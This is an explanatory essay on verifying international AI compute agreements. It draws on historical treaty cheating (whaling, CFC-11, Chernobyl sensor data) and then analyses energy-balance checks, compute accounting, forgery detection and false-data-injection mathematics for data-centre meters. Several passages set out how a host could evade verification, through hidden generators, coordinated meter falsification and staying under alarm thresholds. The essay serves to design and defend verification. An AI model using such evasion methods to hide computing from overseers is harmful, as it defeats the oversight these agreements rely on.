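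Two steel tags provided better evidence. Researchers fired numbered tags into whales to track their movements, and whalers returned any they found. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported finding one tag in a sperm whale and another in a fin whale, but the IWC's records showed that researchers had fired both into humpbacks. Three years later the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that humpbacks were dying much faster than the known catches could explain. He cited the two tags as evidence of secret hunting, without naming the country, but nobody at the IWC followed this up.

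The convention gave members little reason to pursue such evidence, since it had a procedure for reporting their own violations but none for reporting another country's. Norwegian whalers suspected the Soviet Union of violations by 1960, but Norway did not raise this at the IWC because it feared a Soviet walkout. Norway had proposed international observers in the mid-1950s, and the Soviet delegation helped to delay them until 1972. At various times it insisted that observers on Soviet ships come from communist countries, or that other members first agree to new national quotas.

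When observers finally arrived, Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones. Some illegal Soviet catches continued, at least partly with the knowledge of the Japanese observers. Japan had an interest in the catch because it was buying whale meat from the Soviet Union at the time.

### The people who kept the records

Insiders who had kept the real records exposed the false Soviet whaling reports, rather than any outside measurement. In about 1990 Peter Best, a South African biologist looking for data on unborn right whales, could find records of only 13. He asked Alexey Yablokov, a Soviet whale researcher, who replied months later that he had records of about 150. Right whales had been under international protection since 1935, so this number implied that the Soviet Union had secretly killed at least one or two thousand of them.

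Yablokov became science adviser to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In late 1993 he told a conference in Texas that the Soviet catch reports had been false for decades. Several biologists who had sailed with the fleets then helped correct the figures. The most valuable records came from Dmitri Tormosov, as Pacific Standard describes. The fisheries ministry required scientists to burn the record of each whale at the end of a season, but Tormosov had quietly told his colleagues to keep theirs. He stored the collection, which covered 15 seasons, in his potato cellar.

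According to the foreword to Berzin's memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), people who had led the illegal whaling destroyed much of the data. The disclosure came about two decades after the worst of the hunting ended, and it depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union, which treaty negotiators could not have planned for.

### Japanese sperm whales and the legal limit

Researchers also used Tormosov's records to test Japan's figures. Until 1972 the minimum legal length for a sperm whale was 11.6 metres, which few females reach. Whalers sometimes recorded an undersized whale as longer than it was, a practice they called stretching. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) compared Japan's reported catches of females in the Southern Hemisphere between 1960 and 1971 with the true records of one Soviet fleet.

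| Length of female | Soviet fleet, true records | Japanese fleets, reported |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 11.0 m | 5,090 | 97 |
| 11.1–11.5 m | 293 | 16 |
| 11.6–12.0 m | 129 | 5,133 |
| Over 12.0 m | 24 | 553 |
| Total | 5,536 | 5,799 |
| Share of legal length | 2.8% | 98.1% |

Clapham and Ivashchenko used a *chi-squared test*, which measures how far two sets of counts differ from the counts expected if both came from the same population. Across both sets, 51.5% of the whales were of legal length. If both fleets had drawn on the same population in the same way, Japan would have reported about 2,987 legal females, but it reported 5,686. The test squares this gap and divides it by the expected number, does the same for the other three groups (Japanese undersized, Soviet legal and Soviet undersized) and adds up the results. Chance alone would produce a total above 3.84 only one time in twenty. They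 report a total of 3,716, though the standard formula gives about 10,300 for their figures.

The test rules out chance, but the difference could still have an honest explanation. Location is an unlikely one, because the two countries hunted in overlapping areas and took nearly all their females north of 50 degrees south. It also seems unlikely that Japanese gunners were just more selective. Soviet crews wanted large whales too, which counted for more towards their targets, yet only one in 36 of the females they killed was of legal length. At that rate, Japanese gunners would have had to pick their 5,686 legal females from about 200,000 females.

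The bunching of lengths just above the limit is another sign of fabrication, but an honest crew that killed only legal whales would also report most females there. Very long females are rare, and even in the true Soviet records, 129 of the 153 legal females were within half a metre of the limit. The scarcity of lengths just below the limit is harder to explain, because gunners judged the length of a swimming whale by eye, and honest mistakes would have produced many whales slightly too short. Japan reported 16 females in the half-metre below the limit and 5,133 in the half-metre above it, as one would expect if someone had raised short lengths just enough to make them legal.

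IWC scientists noticed in 1964 that suspiciously many whales, especially sperm whales, were at or just above the minimum length. Low oil yields per whale also suggested that Japan and others were taking undersized animals, but the IWC did nothing about either sign.

After observers arrived in 1972, the share of females in the Japanese catch recorded at or above 11.6 metres fell to 9.1%, and the lengths followed a much more natural curve. Clapham and Ivashchenko take this as further evidence of earlier cheating. However, the IWC lowered the minimum legal length to 9.2 metres in the same year, so crews no longer had to exaggerate lengths to reach 11.6 metres or avoid shorter whales. The figures therefore don't show how much of the change was due to the observers and how much to the new limit.

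The pattern was similar in the North Pacific. Japan reported that 97.3% of the 1,568 females it killed in 1968 and 1969 were of legal length, compared with 6.6% of females in the true Soviet data, according to an abstract in *New paper on Japanese whaling*. From 1999, a Japanese scientist and a former whaling station manager published accounts of false records at Japan's coastal stations, but the case against the factory fleets still rests mainly on statistics.

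### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. One of these chemicals, CFC-11, was used mainly in insulating foam. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks CFC-11, but these leaks should shrink over time.

Governments report their own production under this treaty, much as whaling countries reported their own catches. But CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so scientists can estimate total emissions without any government's figures:

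emissions in a year = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed during the year

Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys roughly 2% of the gas each year. Suppose the air holds about 5 million tonnes and sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes in a year. If the total falls by 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 60,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 27,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 73,000 tonnes. A slower decline can therefore reveal new emissions even while the total is still falling.

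In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Researchers could not tell from the global total who was responsible.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) looked for the source using frequent measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, a Japanese island. Members of the team explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that readings at both stations spiked when air arrived from nearby industrial regions, and that the spikes had grown since 2013.

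### From concentrations to emissions

A spike shows that the air picked up CFC-11 on its way to the station, but not where, or how much the source emitted. To work this out, the researchers used *transport models*, which reconstruct the movement of air from weather data. For each region on a map, a model calculates a *sensitivity*, meaning how much the station's reading would rise for every thousand tonnes a year that the region emitted. Each reading then gives an equation:

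reading − background = (sensitivity to A × emissions from A) + (sensitivity to B × emissions from B) + ...

Suppose there are only two regions, A and B. One day the wind blows mainly over A, the sensitivities are 3 for A and 1 for B, and the reading is 17 units above the background. Another day it blows mainly over B, the sensitivities are 1 for A and 2 for B, and the reading is 9 units above the background. Only emissions of 5,000 tonnes a year from A and 2,000 from B fit both readings.

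A real calculation has many more readings and regions, and both the measurements and the weather data contain errors. Several emission maps may fit the data almost equally well, so researchers start with a rough estimate of emissions and use the measurements to correct it. If air from a region rarely reaches a station, they can barely correct the estimate for that region.

Four research groups each calculated the emissions with their own methods. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly because of increases around Shandong and Hebei provinces. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true increase was between 4,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year (one standard deviation). The increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions.

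The rest of the rise had no known source, partly because few stations are close enough to the places that might emit the gas. The team wrote in Dialogue Earth that they would have missed the Chinese source if it had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. They would also have missed a similar source in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

### Secret factories or a false national report?

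The Chinese government disputed the findings. A spokesman for the environment ministry said in May 2019 that earlier investigations had found no large-scale illegal use of CFC-11. Yao Bo, a Chinese meteorological researcher, told Caixin that there were too few stations and that the estimate could be wrong by nearly 50%. The researchers had given a similar uncertainty, but even an error of that size would leave an increase of several thousand tonnes.

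Another objection was that the emissions seemed to require too large a market. Foam releases its gas slowly, and by one rule of thumb, using ten tonnes of CFC-11 leads to one tonne of emissions. An extra 7,000 tonnes of emissions would then imply about 70,000 tonnes of illegal use a year, more than China's production quota for the legal substitute. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, asked who could be using so much. The rule may not apply to secret factories, which could leak much more during production. But later estimates suggested that a lot of new CFC-11 had gone into products. By 2019 eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more of it in foam and other stores than before 2013.

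The increase in CFC-11 emissions was too large and too fast to have come from the demolition of old buildings, a possible innocent source. Emissions of other gases were also evidence of new production. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11, were higher than expected after 2013. They then fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did.

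Evidence gathered in China pointed to private firms. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies and their suppliers, and 18 of the 21 that replied admitted using CFC-11. Local inspectors had already found that one company in Shandong made 1,102 tonnes of it in less than a year. But the environment ministry found CFC-11 at only 10 of the 1,172 businesses it searched. Staff at one factory told the campaigners that they received warnings of inspections and hid their materials, which may help explain the difference.

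The ozone case differed from Soviet whaling, where the ministry responsible for the fleets knew about the illegal catches and had officials falsify the reports. In China, firms seem to have hidden their production from the national authorities, perhaps with some local help. A national report that omits such production is incomplete even if the officials who wrote it didn't know, and air samples cannot show whether they did. A government that did not organise the cheating has less reason to protect it. The Chinese authorities promised a crackdown, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, 10,000 below their 2014–2017 level.

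### A gap that has lasted longer

Measurements of another powerful greenhouse gas, HFC-23, still don't match national reports. Chemical plants produce HFC-23 as a by-product when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical raw material. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required its members to destroy this by-product as far as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) puts global emissions at 14,000 tonnes in 2023, down from a peak of 17,300 tonnes in 2019 but five times what countries had reported for 2021.

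China said in 2018 that it had almost eliminated its HFC-23 emissions from this process. Measurements suggest otherwise, and researchers attribute about a third of the global gap to China, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Ultra-potent greenhouse gases still ‘major problem’*. The researchers also expect significant emissions from India and Russia but have no atmospheric data from either country. The cause of the gap is uncertain, but plants may be releasing gas they claim to destroy, or governments may be relying on incomplete figures.

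HFC-23 should be easier to investigate than CFC-11 because its likely sources are already known. About two dozen Chinese plants probably produce much of the world's HFC-23, and a well-run incinerator can destroy 99.9% of it, as Inside Climate News reports in *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Inspectors could compare each plant's HCFC-22 output with the waste its incinerator burns. But the atmospheric evidence depends on continued funding. In May 2025 the Society of Environmental Journalists (2025) relayed a warning that the United States might cut its support for the global monitoring network.

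### A quantity outside the state's control

The two regimes differed mainly in the quality of the outside evidence. Whaling had some, such as Chittleborough's estimate of how fast humpbacks were dying. But whales are hard to count, and the IWC had no procedure for using such an estimate to challenge a report. Whalers also dismembered each animal at sea, so nobody could measure it later.

CFC-11 was much harder to hide. Once a factory had released the gas, neither the factory's owner nor the Chinese government could remove it from the air or alter the readings in South Korea and Japan. A false report could not change the global total either. A data centre releases nothing so distinctive into the air, but it uses electricity and gives off heat, which a verifier might be able to measure.

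## Can physics show that a data centre's records are false?

Computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a data centre has to remove that heat to keep them working. A host hiding some of its computing would therefore also have to hide the electricity, the heat and the work of the cooling equipment. A verifier could look for hidden computing with a *physical-consistency test*, which checks whether separate records obey the physical laws that connect them. The test resembles UNSCOM's material balance for Iraq's growth medium, but accounts for energy.

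### What honest records have in common

Electricity enters a site through one or more main meters and then divides among the computer halls and the cooling equipment. The readings from the meters on these branches should add up to the main readings, apart from a small loss in transformers and cables.

Nearly all of this electricity leaves the site again as heat. The two can differ for minutes or hours, because batteries store electricity and cooling water takes time to warm up, but over several days they should match closely. Many data centres carry the heat away in water, and a verifier can calculate how much from the water's flow and temperature:

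heat in kilowatts = flow in litres per second × 4.19 × rise in temperature in °C

If 2,860 litres per second warm up by 10°C, they carry away about 120,000 kilowatts, or 120 megawatts (MW).

The cooling equipment responds to both heat and weather. A site that cools by evaporation uses less water on a cold day, when the outside air removes some of the heat directly. Fan power is especially sensitive to extra heat because it rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so moving 43% more air takes almost three times as much power.

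The chips' own power use depends on their work. Chips training a model usually run near full power for long periods, with brief dips when they exchange results or save their progress. Chips answering users' questions use more power when the users are awake.

### Hiding 30 megawatts

Suppose a host declares that its computing equipment draws 70 MW when it really draws 100 MW. Assume also that cooling and electrical losses add 20%, that all the heat leaves by evaporation, and that the computing equipment draws 1.4 kW for each AI chip, or accelerator. These figures are illustrative.

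The site would draw 120 MW and have to get rid of 120 MW of heat. Over a day that is about 10.4 million megajoules. Evaporating a litre of water takes about 2.45 megajoules, so the site would evaporate about 4.2 million litres a day. The hidden 30 MW would run some 21,000 accelerators. To hide them, the host would have to change all of these records:

| Record | True value | Value that fits the declaration |
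|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplier's meter and bills | 2,880 megawatt-hours a day | 2,016 megawatt-hours a day |
| Main site meters | 120 MW | 84 MW |
| Hall and rack meters, added together | 100 MW | 70 MW |
| Fans, pumps and electrical losses | 20 MW | 14 MW |
| Warming of the cooling water, at 2,860 litres per second | 10°C | 7°C |
| Water lost to evaporation, from water meters and bills | 4.2 million litres a day | 3.0 million litres a day |
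| Chips that report their power and temperature | About 71,000 | 50,000 |
| Job logs and network traffic | Work of 71,000 chips | Work of 50,000 chips |
| Purchase, inventory and repair records | 71,000 chips | 50,000 chips |

The host could shorten this list by admitting that the site draws 120 MW and blaming inefficient cooling. It would then be claiming 50 MW of overhead, or 71% of the declared computing load, when the real overhead is 20 MW, or 20% of the real load. A verifier could compare the claimed percentage with the normal overhead for the local climate. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to its own energy estimates. The verifier could also inspect the cooling equipment to test the host's claim.

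An operator could also power the hidden chips from a secret cable or generator. This would keep their electricity off the main meters, but their heat would still have to leave the building. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting sites for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the metered power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

An energy balance cannot show what the chips are computing. If the host truthfully declared 100 MW but secretly used 30 MW of it to train a forbidden model, the meters and water records would all match the declaration.

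### From electricity to computing

Compute accounting is meant to fill this gap. If the verifier has checked declared work that accounts for nearly all of a site's computing, the host cannot have done much secret work on those chips. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the checked work with the total.

The simplest counts the hours for which chips were active and assumes that the host did its declared work efficiently:

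chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

An operation is a single arithmetic step, and utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose each chip in the example can perform at most 7.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the host achieves 50% utilisation. In a 30-day month, the 50,000 declared chips would run for 36 million chip-hours and perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If the verifier's meters showed 51 million active chip-hours, 15 million would be unexplained. The hidden chips could have performed about 5.4 × 10^25 operations in that time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful AI systems of 2024 each took about 10^25 operations to train.

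The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the verifier assumed 35% when the host was achieving 50%, the declared work would seem to need 51 million chip-hours, which would hide the secret work. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a high estimate. But if the verifier assumed 50%, an honest host that achieved only 40% could account for just four-fifths of its chip-hours and might look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a host to improve its software.

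The verifier could instead estimate how many operations the chips performed by multiplying the energy they used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, then compare the result with the declared work. It would have to allow for repeated operations, because chips often recalculate intermediate results during training when fetching stored ones would be slower. If the chips perform 120 operations for every 100 unique ones, a declaration of 100 unique operations is consistent with an estimate of 120. A host could exaggerate this ratio to hide secret work, so the agreement would need to cap it.

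Converting power use into an amount of computing is difficult because the same amount of power can support very different amounts of computing. Utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90%. Chips also use power to move data and lose some through leakage, and a higher clock speed raises their power use faster than their output. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, temperature changes made training speed vary by 1–2% with the time of day.

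Baker and colleagues give a simplified example of how a host could exploit this. One server can do either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The host claims to have run A on the first server and B on the second, for a total of 200 operations. In fact, it ran them the other way round and did 400, which leaves 200 for secret work. The verifier could prevent this by requiring the host to assign jobs efficiently, which an honest host would normally want to do anyway.

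Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic that energy use can give a reasonable estimate of a site's computing, but they caution that such a coarse measurement might reveal only large violations.

The RAND paper's remaining option is to match patterns. Each declared job should produce a characteristic record of power use or data traffic, which the verifier could learn by running the job on similar chips in a secure facility. Chip-hours that matched no declared job would remain unexplained. A host might be able to rewrite a job to use fewer chip-hours but produce the same pattern, and Baker and colleagues call for research on whether this would work. They also note that many of the technologies they describe have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

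### Signs of invented readings

A host that made up its meter readings would have to imitate the small irregularities of real equipment. Meters on the same supply line often fluctuate together, for instance when the grid voltage dips. Someone who drew a smooth curve and added random noise to each meter's readings separately would miss these shared movements. Each sensor also has its own small bias, which may drift over the years and change when a technician recalibrates or replaces the sensor.

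The verifier can compare daily and seasonal patterns in the readings with weather records that the host does not control. The host would need to explain readings that showed no change in fan activity or water use during a heatwave, or a customer service that was equally busy at four in the morning and four in the afternoon.

A forger might simply copy readings from an earlier week. Software can search for long sequences that match exactly, which almost never happens by chance when a sensor is precise enough to register its own noise. However, a broken sensor can also repeat readings, and a host might replay a whole set of genuine readings together so that they stay consistent with each other.

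The last digits can also reveal invented readings. If a meter reports 70.284 MW and its readings normally vary by much more than 0.001 MW, each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 10% of the time. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits and avoid repeating others. A chi-squared test, like the one for Japanese whale lengths, can detect this. But it would also flag genuine readings that the meter had rounded to the nearest 0.005 MW, and it would miss forgeries made with a random-number generator. Benford's law, a rule about first digits, is no use here because almost every reading from a steady 70 MW load begins with a 6 or a 7.

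The timing of changes in sensor records is harder to fake. When a chip starts work, its power use rises almost at once, its temperature follows within seconds, and the cooling water may take minutes to warm up. The verifier can measure the delay between two records by shifting one in time until it best matches the other. The true delay depends on pipe length, water flow and the amount of equipment, so it should differ between halls and change when the pumps speed up. A forger who calculated temperature from power might forget the delay or use the same one for every hall.

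### Results from water plants

Engineers have tested similar methods on industrial equipment, where an attacker might falsify a sensor reading to cause damage. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues worked with a room-sized water-treatment plant. They used a model to predict each reading and compared it with the reading that arrived. A simple test raises an alarm if any single difference is too large, while a cumulative test adds up small differences:

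new total = old total + size of the difference − allowance for normal error

The total cannot fall below zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a chosen limit. Suppose a site meter normally differs from the prediction by 0.3 MW on average, the allowance is 0.4 MW, and the limit is 3 MW. The total then usually stays near zero. If false readings increase the average difference to 0.7 MW, the total grows by about 0.3 MW with each hourly reading and reaches the limit in about ten hours, even if no single reading looks unusual.

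In one experiment, the attackers left an acid pump running while its reported status was off. Both tests were set to a false-alarm probability of 0.01, and only the cumulative test detected the attack. At that rate, a single hourly check would raise a false alarm about every four days, and a hundred independent hourly checks would raise about 24 a day.

The researchers then considered an attacker who knew the model and the alarm limit. Such an attacker can always stay just below the limit, so the researchers measured how much damage the attacker could do undetected. With their best model, the attacker needed more than five minutes to make the water dangerously acidic, compared with less than three with a simpler model. The cumulative test also limited how far an attacker could falsify a tank's water level. When set to give about one false alarm every 170 minutes, it kept the tank from spilling.

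A host that knew the verifier's limits could similarly keep its secret work within them. In the example above, a tolerance of 1% at the main meters would let it hide 1.2 MW, enough for about 700 accelerators. That is far fewer than 21,000, but the total might matter if the host could do the same at many sites.

Many other researchers have used a public dataset from the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore. According to *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), the dataset contains 51 signals recorded over 11 days, with 36 attacks in the last four days. The detector in *DAICS* (2020) found 33 of the attacks but also raised 645 false alarms, so a technician would have had to intervene about 6.6 times an hour. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) reports that another method identified 95.4% of the attack data, but 30% of the data it flagged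 was normal. With a more cautious method, only 8% of the flagged data was normal, but judging by its scores, it missed about 16% of the attack data.

Later results are better. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) reports that the best methods score above 0.97 on both this testbed and a larger one. A score of 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. Most methods did worse on the larger testbed, which has more sensors and is harder to model.

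A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise alarms that no attack caused. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes two detectors that raised no false alarms in normal operation. But a few valves at the plant occasionally stuck by themselves, which could also set off an alarm. The researchers did not count such alarms as false, because the detectors could not distinguish a natural fault from an attack.

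No published trial appears to have tested these methods at a real AI data centre whose operator was trying to cheat. The water plants are an imperfect substitute because their attackers usually altered a few signals and left the rest genuine. A host could try to falsify all its meters in a coordinated way, and would have years of genuine data from its own site to help.

### The radiation readings at Chernobyl

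On 24 February 2022, Russian troops occupied the area around the closed Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine, and readings from radiation detectors there rose sharply. Zero Day's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl* explains that each detector runs on a battery and sends an average reading by radio once an hour to an office in the town of Chernobyl. Software there analyses the readings before they go online. Ukrainian officials said that military vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil.

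Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) showed in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* that disturbed soil could not have caused the spikes. Of 66 working detectors, 39 had reported spikes, the largest 576 times the normal level. The researchers calculated what a detector would read if the top three centimetres of soil within 50 metres of it rose into the air and stayed there for an hour. Even in this extreme case, the reading would have reached only about three times the normal level. They also ruled out a leak from the plant, because the pattern of spikes did not fit one and the readings returned to normal within days.

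The readings were evidently false, but the researchers could not establish why. They suggested that military activity had disrupted the office's reception of the radio signals, and noted in support that a cable-connected detector in the town of Slavutych reported no change. This is weak evidence, since Slavutych lies outside the contaminated zone.

The security researcher Ruben Santamarta argues in Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion* (2024) that someone probably fabricated the radiation spikes reported there in 2022. He found that the 63 spikes, at 42 stations, occurred at only 13 different times. Stations tens of kilometres apart reported spikes in the same minute, and most then fell silent. When technicians exposed the detectors to a strong radiation source during a calibration in 2020, the detectors began to report every few minutes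 instead of falling silent. A separate network at the power plant showed nothing unusual during the 2022 spikes, even where its detectors stood close to ones that had spiked.

Santamarta considers accidental radio interference extremely unlikely. The radio messages contain error-checking codes, so interference should have made them unreadable instead of turning them into believable numbers. He thinks someone inserted false readings at the central computer and blocked the real ones.

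The shared times suggest a problem at a central point, but they do not prove that it was deliberate. Two of the system's stations had already reported the same values at the same times for about 14 months from December 2020, with only two exceptions, and Santamarta himself thinks a configuration mistake was the likely cause. The times may not be entirely reliable either. Wood and colleagues put the first spike at 12:30 at a station called Chapaievka, while Santamarta's list has what appears to be the same reading at 23:30.

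A team led by Ukraine's nuclear regulator later measured radiation where detectors had recorded spikes and found normal levels. The team called the soil explanation "barely plausible" but did not settle on a cause, according to Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024).

Investigators could probably have settled the matter by comparing the readings stored in the detectors with those the office published. Each detector stores its last 12,800 readings, or almost 18 months of hourly data. Wood and colleagues recommended retrieving the stored readings and comparing them with those of older, cable-connected backup detectors. Santamarta knows of no attempt to retrieve them, and newer readings have since overwritten the old ones. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring that each sensor keep a copy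 of its readings and that inspectors collect the copies before they are overwritten.

### Measuring from outside the fence

A verifier with no access to a site can try to estimate its power use from equipment visible from above. The research organisation Epoch AI does this for large AI data centres. Its *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one site in Nebraska can support 237 MW of computing equipment, based on satellite images, a model of cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information about chips. This is an estimate of capacity, so it would not expose the host in the example above. If an outsider found enough cooling for 120 MW at a site that claimed to use 84 MW, the host could say the rest was spare or for future expansion.

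Thermal images come closer to showing actual use. SatVu, a London company, released a satellite image with a resolution as fine as 3.5 metres that shows heat from the cooling systems and electrical equipment of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas. The site uses 700 MW, according to the news report *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, and is much larger than the one in the example. The satellite's camera failed before the company published the image, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.

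A thermal image is difficult to convert into megawatts, because the camera measures radiation from warm surfaces and most of a data centre's heat leaves in moving air or water vapour. Evaporative cooling makes the conversion harder, because the vapour carries away a lot of heat without being very hot. Repeated images could show that a hall was running when the host had declared it idle, but they would be much less useful for distinguishing a load of 84 MW from one of 120 MW. Wasil and colleagues point out that a host could also put the site underground or release its heat into a large body of water.

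Measuring the electricity supply is more precise. Commercial meters for large customers are typically accurate to within about half a percent, or 0.6 MW for a 120 MW site, so a 36 MW discrepancy would be obvious. But the verifier would need access to the supply line or an electricity company willing to give it honest readings.

A verifier could also study power quality, meaning small disturbances in the grid's voltage and current. Computer power supplies slightly distort the alternating current, and thousands of chips working in step can make a site's load swing within seconds. Sensors elsewhere on the grid might detect these effects, but the signals weaken with distance and mix with disturbances from other customers, and batteries can smooth out the swings. It is unclear how accurately this method could measure a hidden load.

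Small sites are harder to identify. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the computing power of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw about 1 MW. From outside, its power use would look much like that of a large hospital or a refrigerated warehouse. A host could also avoid the grid by generating its own electricity.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification* (2026) concludes that a secret underwater data centre would be much harder to detect once finished. During construction, a verifier could watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and track the ships that lay power cables.

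## Can a state make all its false records agree?

A host that controls every meter can make its false readings agree perfectly. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this for electricity grids, where an intruder might falsify readings to mislead operators. The same mathematics shows how many meters a verifier would need to control.

### How false readings pass a consistency test

Grid operators use software that estimates the state of the grid from many meter readings and checks how well those readings fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker could defeat this check. They start from a standard equation:

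z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities the operator wants to work out, and e is the meters' small errors. H is a table, based on the grid's layout, showing how much each quantity contributes to each reading.

The software finds the values of x that best fit the readings. It then calculates the *residual*, the part of the readings that this estimate leaves unexplained:

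residual = z − H × estimate

A large residual raises an alarm, and a careless forgery will usually cause one. But suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by some amount c, and adds exactly H × c to the readings. The estimate then moves by c, and the residual becomes:

(z + Hc) − H × (estimate + c) = z − H × estimate

The added terms cancel, so the residual does not change. The false readings are the ones the meters would have produced if the grid had been in the false state.

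Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker needs to know the grid's layout and have access to its meters, which is hard for an outsider. A host would normally have both, because its engineers designed the site and maintain the equipment.

The attacker may need to tamper with only a few meters. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, changing ten was usually enough to plant a chosen error in one chosen quantity. Four were enough if the attacker would accept any error at all. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) describes a smaller test grid where two were enough.

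### A site with three meters

Suppose a data centre has a main meter and one meter in each of its two halls. Hall A draws 70 MW and hall B draws 30 MW, so the main meter should read 100 MW, ignoring cooling and electrical losses. But the host has declared that hall B is switched off.

| Situation | Site meter | Hall A | Hall B | Site minus halls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
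| Host falsifies the site and hall B meters | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier controls the site meter, host falsifies hall B | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Verifier controls the site meter, host falsifies both halls | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden generator powers hall B, all meters honest | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

If the host controls all three meters, it can report 70, 70 and 0 MW, and the figures add up. If the verifier controls the site meter, the host's other two figures leave 30 MW unexplained.

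The host could then admit to the full 100 MW but claim that hall A used all of it. This would matter if the agreement allowed hall A to serve customers but required hall B to stay idle. A second trusted meter in either hall prevents this. If the site draws 100 MW and hall B draws 30 MW, hall A must be drawing 70 MW.

The host can defeat even two trusted meters by connecting a hidden generator to the equipment in hall B, bypassing the meters. Nobody has falsified a reading, but the verifier has wrongly assumed in H that all the electricity passes through the main meter. Better authentication would not help, so the verifier would have to look for the generator or the extra heat.

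### How many meters must the verifier control?

Liu and colleagues proved that in a system with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 of the meters can always create a false state that passes the test. The example has three meters and two unknowns, the loads of the two halls, so controlling any two meters is enough.

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves the corresponding rule for the defender, that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. These are a minimal set of readings from which the operator can calculate every unknown, so there must be as many of them as there are unknowns. Each must also add information the others don't, so two trusted meters on the same cable would count as one.

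*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) says that a large grid could need several hundred protected meters. A defender who cares about only some quantities may need fewer. The paper proves that a quantity is safe if and only if it can be calculated from the protected meters alone. A verifier interested only in the total power of a site with one supply line would therefore need one trusted meter on that line, but it would need 500 trusted readings to know the load of each of 500 racks.

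An inspection can take the place of a meter. The same proof lets the operator verify some quantities independently, so an inspector who confirmed that hall B was switched off would supply the missing information for that moment.

The proof covers a linear model of readings taken at one time. Records of heat and of the delays between sensors give the verifier more equations to check, and a forger would need a better model of the site to satisfy them all. But a host that controls all those records too can still make false ones that agree with each other and with the laws of physics.

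### Power smoothing

Even an accurate power reading may reveal little about what the chips are doing, because honest operators have good reasons to disguise their pattern of power use. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that when chips pause together during training to exchange results, an Nvidia H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly. Across a large training job, the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts within milliseconds to seconds, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

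Such swings in power demand can destabilise a grid, and *EasyRider* reports that some proposed data centres have been refused permission for this reason. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites connection rules that limit how much a site's demand may oscillate.

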